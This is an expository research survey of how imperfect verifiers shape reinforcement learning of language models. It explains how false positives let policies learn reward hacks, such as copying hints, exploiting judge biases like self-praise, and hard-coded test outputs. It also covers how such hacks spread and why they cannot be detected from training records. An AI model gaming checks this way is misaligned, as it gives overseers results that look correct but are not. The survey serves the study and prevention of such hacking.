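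Developers also often fine-tune models on the responses accepted during resampling, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that false positives then enter the dataset as mislabelled examples. A model that copies this dataset faithfully reaches the end state of the replicator equation in one step, with N gone and the ratio of H to G unchanged. Reinforcement learning takes many steps, and each updated policy generates the responses for the next step, so even a slight preference for H or G can compound.

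### What breaks the tie

Such a preference nearly always exists, because gradient training doesn't keep the ratio of H to G fixed. A language model's probabilities come from a softmax, which exponentiates a number for each option and divides by the total. Moya and colleagues work out the case of a single prompt with one response in each group:

d log(H/G)/dt = (1 − G − H) × (H − G)

The more common of the two accepted responses becomes even more common relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. When the verifier accepts 99% of responses, this equation gives a hacked share of about 0.4%, instead of 9.1%, from the easier prompt's starting point, and 99.9% from the harder prompt's. The competition among correct paths in *Rate or Fate?* ends the same way.

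In such a model, a hack that takes one form has an advantage over correct answers that take many. Suppose correct answers have a total probability of 10%, made up of twenty solutions at 0.5% each, while a single hack has a probability of 1%. The hack comes to dominate because it is the most probable accepted response. Real policies are less simple because responses share parameters, so reinforcing one correct solution usually makes similar ones more likely too.

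Moya and colleagues derive a condition that allows for shared parameters. For each group, take the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. Call these directions s_G, s_H and s_N. Under exact gradient ascent on the verifier reward, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

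The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common.

The first term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. The dot between the brackets is a dot product, which is positive if the two directions point broadly the same way. So leakage is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers over hacks.

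Suppose, for example, that the policy can adjust only the length of its responses, and that rejected answers average 100 words and correct ones 200. If hacks average 300 words, the leakage is (3 − 2) × (2 − 1) = 1, with length measured in hundreds of words. Rewarding correct answers then teaches the policy to write longer responses, which makes hacks more common even if they are very rare. If hacks are close to zero words long, the leakage is (0 − 2) × (2 − 1) = −2 and the hack bias is 4q, so the hacked share grows only if it already exceeds one half.

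When the hacked share is small, the hack bias is close to zero, so the sign of the leakage determines whether hacks begin to spread. The condition is therefore more informative for rare exploits than the replicator equation, but it is harder to use because measuring leakage requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simplified setting where a policy picks one response per prompt and immediately receives a reward. The bandit had eight prompts, each with 16 responses in each group, so the researchers could calculate every probability and gradient exactly. The verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start. The leakage was −1 and the hack bias was 4q, so the hacked share should initially grow only if it started above 0.25.

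The results agree. Starting from a hacked share of 0.1, both the verifier reward and the rate of correct answers rose. Starting from 0.5, correctness fell throughout the run while the verifier reward rose. Starting from 0.3, correctness first rose and then fell. In that run the hacked share was growing from the start, but at first the verifier reward rose fast enough to make up for it. Correctness falls only when

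(G + H) × dq/dt > (1 − q) × d(G + H)/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the policy produces fewer rejected responses. A small neural network showed the same three patterns.

In another comparison, the researchers kept the hacked share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness began to fall early with a leakage of +1, but rose throughout the plotted range with a leakage of −3. The features of the rejected responses can therefore determine whether the policy moves towards hacks. However, none of these runs began with a small FPR. The starting values work out at 17% to 50%, so the bandits confirm the growth condition but don't show a rare exploit taking over.

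### A language model that copied the hint

In the language-model experiment, the model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one mistake. A model that copies the hint passes the verifier without solving the problem.

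Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each:

| Average over five runs | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

If the ratio of hacks to correct answers had stayed fixed, about 44% of the final responses would have been correct. The actual share was far lower, so the update must have favoured copying the hint over solving the task. Copying may be easier to reinforce than six separate replacements, but Moya and colleagues did not measure leakage or hack bias in the language model.

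Hacks already outnumbered correct answers when the experiment began, because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint. With a second mixture of examples, the hacked share rose from 61.2% to 99.5%. Both runs show that training can amplify an established exploit within 320 sampled responses. They don't show whether the model would have improved from a hacked share of 10%, as the bandits did.

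### Why the training record cannot reveal hacks

In the replicator model, a policy that starts with 0.1% correct answers and 1% hacks ends up right 9% of the time, while one that starts with 1% correct answers and 0.1% hacks ends up right 91% of the time. In both cases, the verifier reward rises from 1.1% to 100% along exactly the same curve. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients is not enough to tell accepted errors from correct answers.

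The proof compares two cases of the same training run, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so with the same random draws the two runs produce identical records. An alarm that tries to detect hacks from the record must therefore go off equally often in both cases, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

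Even if we know that some accepted responses are hacks, we cannot reliably tell which ones from the record alone. If we divide the accepted responses into correct answers and hacks in any way, then swap the two labels, the record is again unchanged. Any method for labelling a particular response therefore has an error rate of at least one half under one of the two versions. For the same reason, no update based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce hacks and preserve correct answers, because an update that does so in one version reduces correct answers and preserves hacks in the other.

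This limit also applies to the KL penalty, which restricts how far the policy can move but not in which direction. If the average divergence from the reference model is 0.02, for example, the probability of hacks can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. This bound is useful if the reference model rarely hacks, but it also applies to the probability of correct answers.

The proof is a worst-case result over every version of the truth that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones. A person who reads a response that hard-codes the expected outputs of the tests knows it isn't a real solution because they understand the task, not because of the verdicts. The proof rules out a general detector based only on training statistics, such as a characteristic shape of the reward curve, but it doesn't rule out a monitor that understands the task.

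### Correcting the updates with audits

Moya and colleagues add the missing information by auditing accepted responses to find out whether each one is truly correct. They use the hacks they find to estimate the gradient of the total probability of hacks, then subtract a multiple of that gradient from the update. This is similar to penalizing each hack that an audit finds. If they audit only a quarter of the accepted responses, they count each hack they find four times so that the estimate is right on average.

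Suppressing hacks may also suppress correct answers, because the two share parameters. The full method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate:

correction = −λ × P × ∇H

Here λ is the strength of the correction, ∇H is the gradient of the probability of hacks, and P removes any component along the gradient of the verifier reward. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so a correction that doesn't change the acceptance rate must raise the probability of correct answers by as much as it lowers the probability of hacks. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the growth of hacks that the verifier reward causes, hacks become rarer and correct answers more common.

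Under further assumptions, the hacked share at time t is at most

q(0) × e^(−λκt) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

where D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks, and κ measures how effective the correction remains during training. The effect of the initial hacked share fades, and the second term leaves a limit of D/(4λκ), which a stronger correction lowers. The guarantee requires exact gradients, correct audit labels, audits that cover all the hacks the policy produces, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. It also requires κ to stay above zero throughout, which nobody can check in advance.

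In the language-model experiment, the correction worked even with few audits:

| Correct answers after training | Every accepted response audited | Half audited | A quarter audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With projection | 97.2% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Without projection | 98.4% | 97.2% | 96.1% |

With projection, the quarter setting needed 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. The simpler version without projection ended slightly higher in every column, so these runs give no evidence that projection improves the final result. Projection did help earlier, since with full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with it and 65.6% without it.

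The task was favourable to sparse audits. More than half of the accepted responses were hacks at the start, so most audits found one. Nearly all of the hacks probably came from copying the hint, so a few examples could represent the rest. On the easier prompt above, only one audit in eleven would find a hack. If the hacks were also of many different kinds, a small sample would miss most of them. In the bandit experiments with a fixed set of audited responses, low coverage left the probability of hacks high. Audits also fail if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the verifier.

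### Continuous rewards

Researchers studied the same problem earlier in training from human feedback, where a learned reward model gives each response a score instead of a pass or fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimising such a score too hard eventually lowers the responses' true quality. They called this overoptimization, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) recount in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

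Kwa and colleagues write the score as true quality plus an error, and show that whether a KL penalty can control the error depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can raise its average score by making a few extremely overrated responses slightly more common. For example, raising the probability of a response with a score of 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 to the average. Some policies can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original policy, while their true quality is no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

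They find the same divide when they select responses with scores above a threshold, the continuous counterpart of resampling. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error makes the selected responses no better than average. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, the average quality of the selected responses keeps rising.

A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot produce this effect, because no response can earn an extreme reward. Kwa and colleagues note that the same is true of any bounded reward. They also found that two open reward models appeared to have light-tailed scores, which suggests that extreme errors do not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. They favor the explanation that error and quality are not independent, so the responses with the largest errors tend to be bad. This dependence is closer to the systematic errors of a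 pass-or-fail verifier, where a hack earns no more than a correct answer.

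## Are false positives worse than false negatives at the same rate?

When errors are random, which kind is worse depends on how often the policy is right. False positives do more harm on problems it mostly fails, and false negatives do more harm on problems it mostly solves. When errors depend on a feature of the response, false positives are usually worse, because training makes them more common and false negatives rarer.

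### Random errors on hard and easy prompts

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random and never rejects a correct one has a J of 0.9. So does a verifier that rejects 10% of correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. The expected advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J/σ, so any difference between the two verifiers must come from σ. In *Rate or Fate?*, σ² equals a(1 − a), where a is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The table compares the two verifiers on a hard prompt, which the policy solves 1% of the time, and an easy one, which it solves 99% of the time.

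| Prompt and error | Answers accepted | J/σ | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are wrong | Groups of eight with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, FPR 10% | 10.9% | 2.9 | 9% | 100% | 60% |
| Hard, FNR 10% | 0.9% | 9.5 | 100% | 99.9% | 7% |
| Easy, FPR 10% | 99.1% | 9.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 7% |
| Easy, FNR 10% | 89.1% | 2.9 | 100% | 9% | 60% |

On the hard prompt, acceptances are rare and carry most of the information, and false positives swamp them. The same is true of rejections and false negatives on the easy prompt. The two halves of the table are exact mirror images. If s is the success rate, the verifier accepts a share a = (1 − FNR) × s + FPR × (1 − s). Swapping the FPR with the FNR and s with 1 − s turns a into 1 − a, which leaves σ and J unchanged. At a success rate of 50%, the two errors therefore do equal harm.

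In a numerical solution of the equation from *Rate or Fate?*, with time in units of 1/η, a policy needs about 41 units to go from 1% to 50% correct under the verifier with false positives and 21 under the one with false negatives. By symmetry, these times swap from 50% to 99%, so the total is 62 units with either verifier, compared with 39 for a perfect one. But a run on hard problems often stops in the first half, where false positives look worse. That fits the Python experiments at J = 0.3, where success rates stayed below 21% and false positives did more harm.

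All of this assumes large groups. In a group of eight with mixed verdicts, σ cannot be smaller than 0.33, so no answer can get an advantage above 2.65. Averaged over all groups of eight on the hard prompt, a correct answer leads a wrong one by about 2.4 with false negatives and 2.1 with false positives, a much smaller difference than 9.5 against 2.9. With Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, the average lead is the same for both kinds of error.

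The remaining difference in small groups is mostly in how noisy the updates are. With false positives, 60% of groups on the hard prompt produce an update, but 87% of those groups contain no correct answer. These updates largely cancel out over many groups. With false negatives, almost no groups produce an update, and the few updates that occur reinforce only correct answers.

### What the coding experiments measured

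Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. Each prompt had 16 rollouts, and the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. A response without a code block received −0.25 regardless of the noise. In the main runs, they reversed every test result in a group with a set probability, so the FPR and FNR were equal. The table shows the average reward on the test problems late in training, from 3 to 6 runs per noise rate.

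| Groups reversed | J | Average reward | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

At noise rates up to 20%, the observed losses are below one point, although the intervals include losses of nearly three points. At 50%, where J is zero, the average was 0.355 and the runs differed widely. In a preliminary test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the scores were 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% noise, but each came from a single run.

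Errors on single rollouts lowered scores more. When the researchers independently reversed the verdicts on 10% of rollouts, the best score fell by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 for GLM4 9B, an open model from another family. Reversing 10% of individual test results reduced the best scores by 4.6 and 3.0 points, respectively. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

The average reward for a given program is the same whether errors reverse the verdicts for a whole group or for individual rollouts, so the difference must come from how GRPO compares rewards within the group. Reversing every verdict in a group only changes the sign of its advantages, and if all 16 programs are correct, there are no advantages to reverse. Independent errors at a rate of 10% would give mixed verdicts to 81% of these all-correct groups. If the verifier wrongly fails just one program, that program gets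 an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each, although all 16 should get the same advantage. A policy that already passes most tests produces many all-correct groups.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations with one run each. This looks like a direct test of whether false positives are worse, but the design rules out a difference. For each group, one random decision determined whether every failed test became a pass, and another determined whether every passed test became a failure. If only one of these happens, all the programs in the group end up with the same test score. There is then nothing for GRPO to compare, so the false positives never reward a wrong program above a correct one. If both happen, all the advantages change sign. With an FPR of a and an FNR of b, the average advantage is

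(1 − a)(1 − b) × A − ab × A = (1 − a − b) × A

which is J × A, and swapping a and b changes nothing. The format penalty breaks the symmetry slightly, but the paper's bound on the resulting difference is about 0.001%. Two runs with swapped rates could still end up apart by chance. A sweep with independent errors on each rollout would have been able to show an asymmetry, and on a policy with scores near 0.9 the theory predicts that false negatives would be the more expensive error.

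### Seeking and avoiding

Systematic errors create an incentive that random errors don't. Suppose a phrase appears in half of a policy's responses, whether they are right or wrong, and the policy solves 40% of problems. One faulty verifier accepts every response with the phrase, and another rejects every response with it. Both grade all other responses correctly, so the first has an FPR of 50%, the second has an FNR of 50%, and J is 0.5 for both.

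The two verifiers start with equal error rates, but training makes the first useless and the second perfect, because the policy moves toward the responses that get more reward. Under the first verifier, a response with the phrase gets a reward of 1 and a response without it gets 0.4 on average. The policy adopts the phrase, which raises the FPR to 100% and lowers J to zero. Under the second, a response with the phrase gets 0 and a response without it still gets 0.4 on average, so the policy drops the phrase, the FNR falls to zero, and J rises to 1.

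*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes testing verifiers for such faults before training, concentrates on false positives for the same reason: false negatives are undesirable, but false positives lead more directly to reward hacking. To exploit a false positive, the policy only has to sample an incorrect response that passes and then sample similar ones more often, which requires no access to the verifier's code.

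A false negative leaves the policy an incentive to be correct in some other way, whereas an exploited false positive removes that incentive. The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues support both parts of this argument. Their models lost little by giving up displayed formulas, which the verifier rejected, because a sum can be written in many other acceptable ways.

### When false negatives do lasting damage

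This argument holds only if the policy has another way to be correct that the verifier will accept, and it has none if the checker rejects every answer in a subject area. Real checkers come closer to this outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. When a scientific answer is a phrase that can be worded many ways, a policy may be unable to guess the wording the checker expects.

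False negatives also do harm on hard prompts, because a policy seldom produces a second correct answer to replace a rejected one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If a verifier rejected 49% of correct responses at random, a prompt with a 1% success rate would receive some reward in 4.0% of groups of eight responses, down from 7.7%. If it instead rejected every correct response to some hard prompts and none to others, about half of the hard prompts would never give a reward.

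*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes false negatives as particularly common in mathematics training, where brittle matching rules deprive the policy of signal. Correcting them can help. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, the small judge that re-examines rejected answers, raised average scores from 51.8 to 54.5 in its developers' own experiments.

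False negatives alone can also make a policy worse, because avoiding them may lead it to a less accurate way of solving problems. The switch to Chinese under the ban on English left the sums accurate, but it might reduce accuracy on another task. Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems when it reasons in English and 30% in Chinese, and the verifier's only error is to reject a share of the correct answers reached in English. Once that share exceeds one half, the average reward for reasoning in English is below 0.3, so training favours Chinese and the true success rate falls towards 30%.

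### Precision or recall?

Designers often face this question as a choice between precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, or 1 minus the hacked share. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus the FNR. In an earlier version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues advised raising precision even if recall falls. In the current version, they withdraw that advice and say that their results establish no general preference.

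The advice was based on a comparison of two judges, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, which predicted whether each test would pass instead of running it. Both had recall above 90%. The smaller judge had slightly higher recall but much lower precision. The policy trained with the larger judge peaked at 0.871 and the one trained with the smaller judge at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards.

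Each judge had only one run, and the comparison was not between equal error rates because the smaller judge was also less accurate overall. The researchers also measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it trained, and precision depends on how many of those outputs are correct. A judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 5% has a precision of 95% if the policy is right 85% of the time, but 83% if the policy is right 60% of the time. Low precision can therefore be a result of poor training as well as a cause of it.

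The general case for precision has four premises:

1. Accepting a wrong answer distorts an update more than rejecting a correct one.
2. The same kind of wrong answer keeps passing, so the damage accumulates.
3. A policy can replace a rejected correct answer with another one that passes.
4. A stricter verifier removes the false positives that do the damage.

With random errors, the claim about distortion holds only on prompts that the policy solves less than half of the time. The damage does not accumulate, and the policy cannot avoid random rejections, but these only slow its learning. Accepting more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives at the same J therefore helps on hard prompts and hurts on easy ones, and a dataset usually contains both kinds of prompt.

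If an answer key has a misprint, the checker rejects every correct answer to that prompt, and the damage accumulates there. Making the checker stricter would not help, because the error is in the key, which the checker already applies correctly.

When a trigger works on every prompt and the policy can reach it, accumulation is the main danger and rejected answers can usually be replaced, but the premise about strictness is doubtful. A trigger that is still rare hardly affects precision or the FPR, and stricter grading can make it more attractive. Suppose real attempts succeed 60% of the time and a trigger always earns 1. If a lenient verifier passes a random 10% of the wrong answers from real attempts, those attempts earn 0.64 on average. If a strict verifier passes none of these wrong answers but rejects 30% of the correct ones, real attempts earn 0.42. Excluding the trigger, the strict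 verifier raises precision from 94% to 100%, but it also increases the trigger's advantage from 0.36 to 0.58. By the replicator equation, the trigger would go from ten times rarer than real attempts to ten times more common in 7.9 units of time instead of 12.8.

### Training on rejections alone

Instead of making the verifier stricter, a trainer can trust its rejections more than its acceptances. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose this for checks that a correct answer must pass but a wrong one may pass too. The public tests of a programming problem are an example. Their method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. The push against a response y is proportional to

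2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the policy and the reference model, and β sets how sharply the push changes. The push equals 1 when the two probabilities are the same and fades as the policy makes the response less likely. The method also multiplies each update by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, there is no update, because pushing the policy away from eight failures doesn't steer it toward a correct response. The forward correction described earlier instead penalises all eight.

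Xu and colleagues measured several verifiers before training and compared NOPO with GRPO. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, and the last column is the difference in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Benchmark and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | NOPO's lead over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, public tests | 12.1% | 64.5% | 3.6 |
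| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 10.8% | 24.0% | 3.4 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.7 |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 65.2% | 73.0% | 5.0 |
| OlympiadBench, the model as its own judge | 87.5% | 46.3% | 0.9 |

The three sets of public tests show the effect of difficulty in real verifiers. Their FPRs are similar, but on TACO most accepted programs are wrong. These tests never reject a correct program, so the figures imply that about 6% of the model's programs were correct on TACO and about 25% on the other two.

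However, NOPO's lead does not increase with the share of false positives. It is largest on CodeContests, where acceptances are most reliable, and with Qwen3-8B, NOPO trails by 0.5 points on OlympiadBench. This may be partly because NOPO learns only from flagged answers, and the judge there flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, leaving little training data.

NOPO also differs less from ordinary training than its name suggests. As with the forward correction, penalising rejections with −1 pushes the policy in the same average direction as rewarding all acceptances, including false ones, with +1. While the policy is still close to the reference model, NOPO's weighting mainly changes how much each prompt counts. GRPO divides by σ, which gives extra weight to prompts with few acceptances, whereas NOPO multiplies by the acceptance rate, which gives them very little. These prompts are often the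 hard ones, where false positives make up most of what the verifier accepts, so NOPO's weighting may protect the policy from some false positives while slowing learning where the policy has most to learn.

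## Which of a verifier's false positives does a policy learn to exploit?

A verifier usually accepts several kinds of wrong answer, but a policy trained against it learns to exploit only some of them. Which ones it exploits depends mainly on whether the policy ever produces the feature that triggers the false positive, whether that feature works on every prompt, and how hard it is to produce.

### How often the policy already produces the trigger

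Training can reinforce a trigger only after it appears in a rollout that the verifier accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a single number, the exposure of a pattern:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × acceptance rate of the pattern

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of rollouts and passes 60% of the time produces an average of 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that always passes but appears in only 0.3% of rollouts produces 0.8. The second pattern would look worse in a test of the verifier alone, but the policy is rewarded about four times as often for the first.

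Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns that contain no real solution but that some judges accept. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses fitted any of these patterns, and runs that started from a policy without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with each pattern mixed in at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

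The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the most frequent in only two. When a pattern had twice the exposure, the policy began exploiting it in about half as many steps. In these runs, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92, or 0.75% of rollouts.

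Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts the first exploit better than later ones. In several runs, a second pattern overtook the first. Once most rollouts in a group contain the first exploit, the group's mean reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Another pattern then has a positive advantage on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the first exploit.

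Comparisons between training runs are less reliable than comparisons within one. *SimHack* (2026) reports that hacking doesn't necessarily come to dominate sooner in a policy with a higher initial hacking rate, and that it can come to dominate at very different times when the same starting policy is trained with different recipes. The exposure result is consistent with this because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing within the same run, under a fixed recipe.

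### Exploits inherited from fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, and these solutions can introduce a trigger. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number puzzle in a coding environment, where a model could also pass the check without solving the puzzle. They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to pass without solving the puzzle, while the other six got better at solving it.

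The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed illegitimately. All six still started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. Within 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the check, and their hacking rates later peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

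When the researchers removed the hacked solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, so the small share of hacked solutions had caused that model's hacking. They may also have determined which exploit it learned. When fine-tuned with them, the model relied almost entirely on one method, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, used a different one.

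Khalifa and colleagues also tested fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacked. Higher shares generally led to earlier hacking. With a 5% share, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of its responses, although it was fine-tuned on only 100 hacked examples. In the first experiment, it was fine-tuned on about 187 and hacked in less than 20% of its responses. The proportion of hacked examples seems to matter more than their number, although the smaller dataset also gave the model fewer honest solutions to learn from.

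*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle environment with hacked solutions in 10% of the demonstrations, and the policy again quickly learned the exploit under ordinary RLVR.

### Triggers that accompany good answers

A trigger can also become more common because it happens to occur in good answers, which training reinforces anyway. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. A clean judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, and a biased judge checks whether the response has a chosen feature. The policy receives

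reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus.

The four biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid output format. For each bias, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers defined the start of hacking as the first step at which both the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds. Since the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

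They also measured how each feature related to success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A response counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses by the odds of finding it in the others. For example, the ratio would be 0.53 if the feature appeared in 10% of successful responses and about 17% of the others.

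The table lists the six exploited settings. "Produced on request" is the share of trials in which Qwen3-4B showed the feature when asked. The last column compares the final model with one trained on the clean score alone, using IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench's own benchmark for the other dataset.

| Dataset and bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Produced on request | Difference from clean training, in points |
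|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 98.7% | −4.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 100% | −3.0 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 100% | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 66% | −6.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 95% | −11.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 95% | −9.6 |

The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those kinds of response for the policy to discover in a training run of normal length.

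Policies generally took longer to exploit features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues explain that training for good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, so a feature that goes with success becomes more common before the policy has learned to produce it for the bonus. The same training discourages a feature that goes with failure, which slows its spread.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. It comes from six runs, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was only the third to take off. The rank correlation is −0.83, and with six runs a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The odds ratio also ignores how common each feature was at the start, which strongly affected the timing in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

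The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the bias with the lower odds ratio had the earlier onset, contrary to the explanation, although the researchers report that the relationship held at every size. With a bonus of 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the format bias on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316. The contrast between self-praise and the other biases is better evidence for the explanation, because it is larger than the differences among those other biases and appears on both datasets.

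### Why it matters whether a trigger works on every prompt

Suppose a batch contains 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. A trigger that works on all prompts and appears in 0.5% of rollouts produces about 2.6 rewards per batch, all of which push the policy in the same direction.

Now suppose that a false positive works on only one prompt, and that the policy produces it in 0.5% of its attempts at that prompt. The chance that it appears among the prompt's eight rollouts in an epoch (one pass through the data) is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 4%, so the policy would need about 25 epochs on average to produce it once. If the dataset has 6,400 prompts, each epoch has 100 batches, and the policy would receive about 256 rewards per epoch from the trigger that works everywhere.

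A dataset may have many of these isolated errors. If each of the 6,400 prompts has its own accepted wrong answer, and the policy produces each one 0.5% of the time, a batch again contains about 2.6 rewarded false positives. The FPR is the same as for the trigger that works on every prompt, but each reward reinforces a different answer, so learning one doesn't help the policy on other prompts.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this difference with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among the 100 two-digit strings. The verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on each prompt, and the researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer.

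| | Every prompt has its own accepted wrong answer | All 64 prompts share one |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked share after training, averaged over prompts | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| True accuracy after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The hacked share was about 12.8% before training, so the policy largely stopped giving the wrong answers that worked on only one prompt. The result for the shared answer is less clear, because the final hacked share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting level. At the next higher learning rate, however, the hacked share for the shared answer rose by 60 percentage points on average.

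One step of algebra explains why sharing matters. Let V be the verifier's pass rate, and let u be the share of prompts on which it accepts a given wrong answer. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward without dividing by σ, the answer has an advantage of 1 − V on prompts where it passes and −V on prompts where it fails. Averaged over all prompts, this is

u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

An answer that passes on 30% of prompts therefore gains probability while the pass rate is 20%, but loses probability once the pass rate reaches 50%. An answer that passes on only one prompt in 64 almost always loses probability, because the rejections on other prompts outweigh its rewards. In the full theory, u also depends on how often the model gives the answer on each prompt and how strongly an update on one prompt affects the others.

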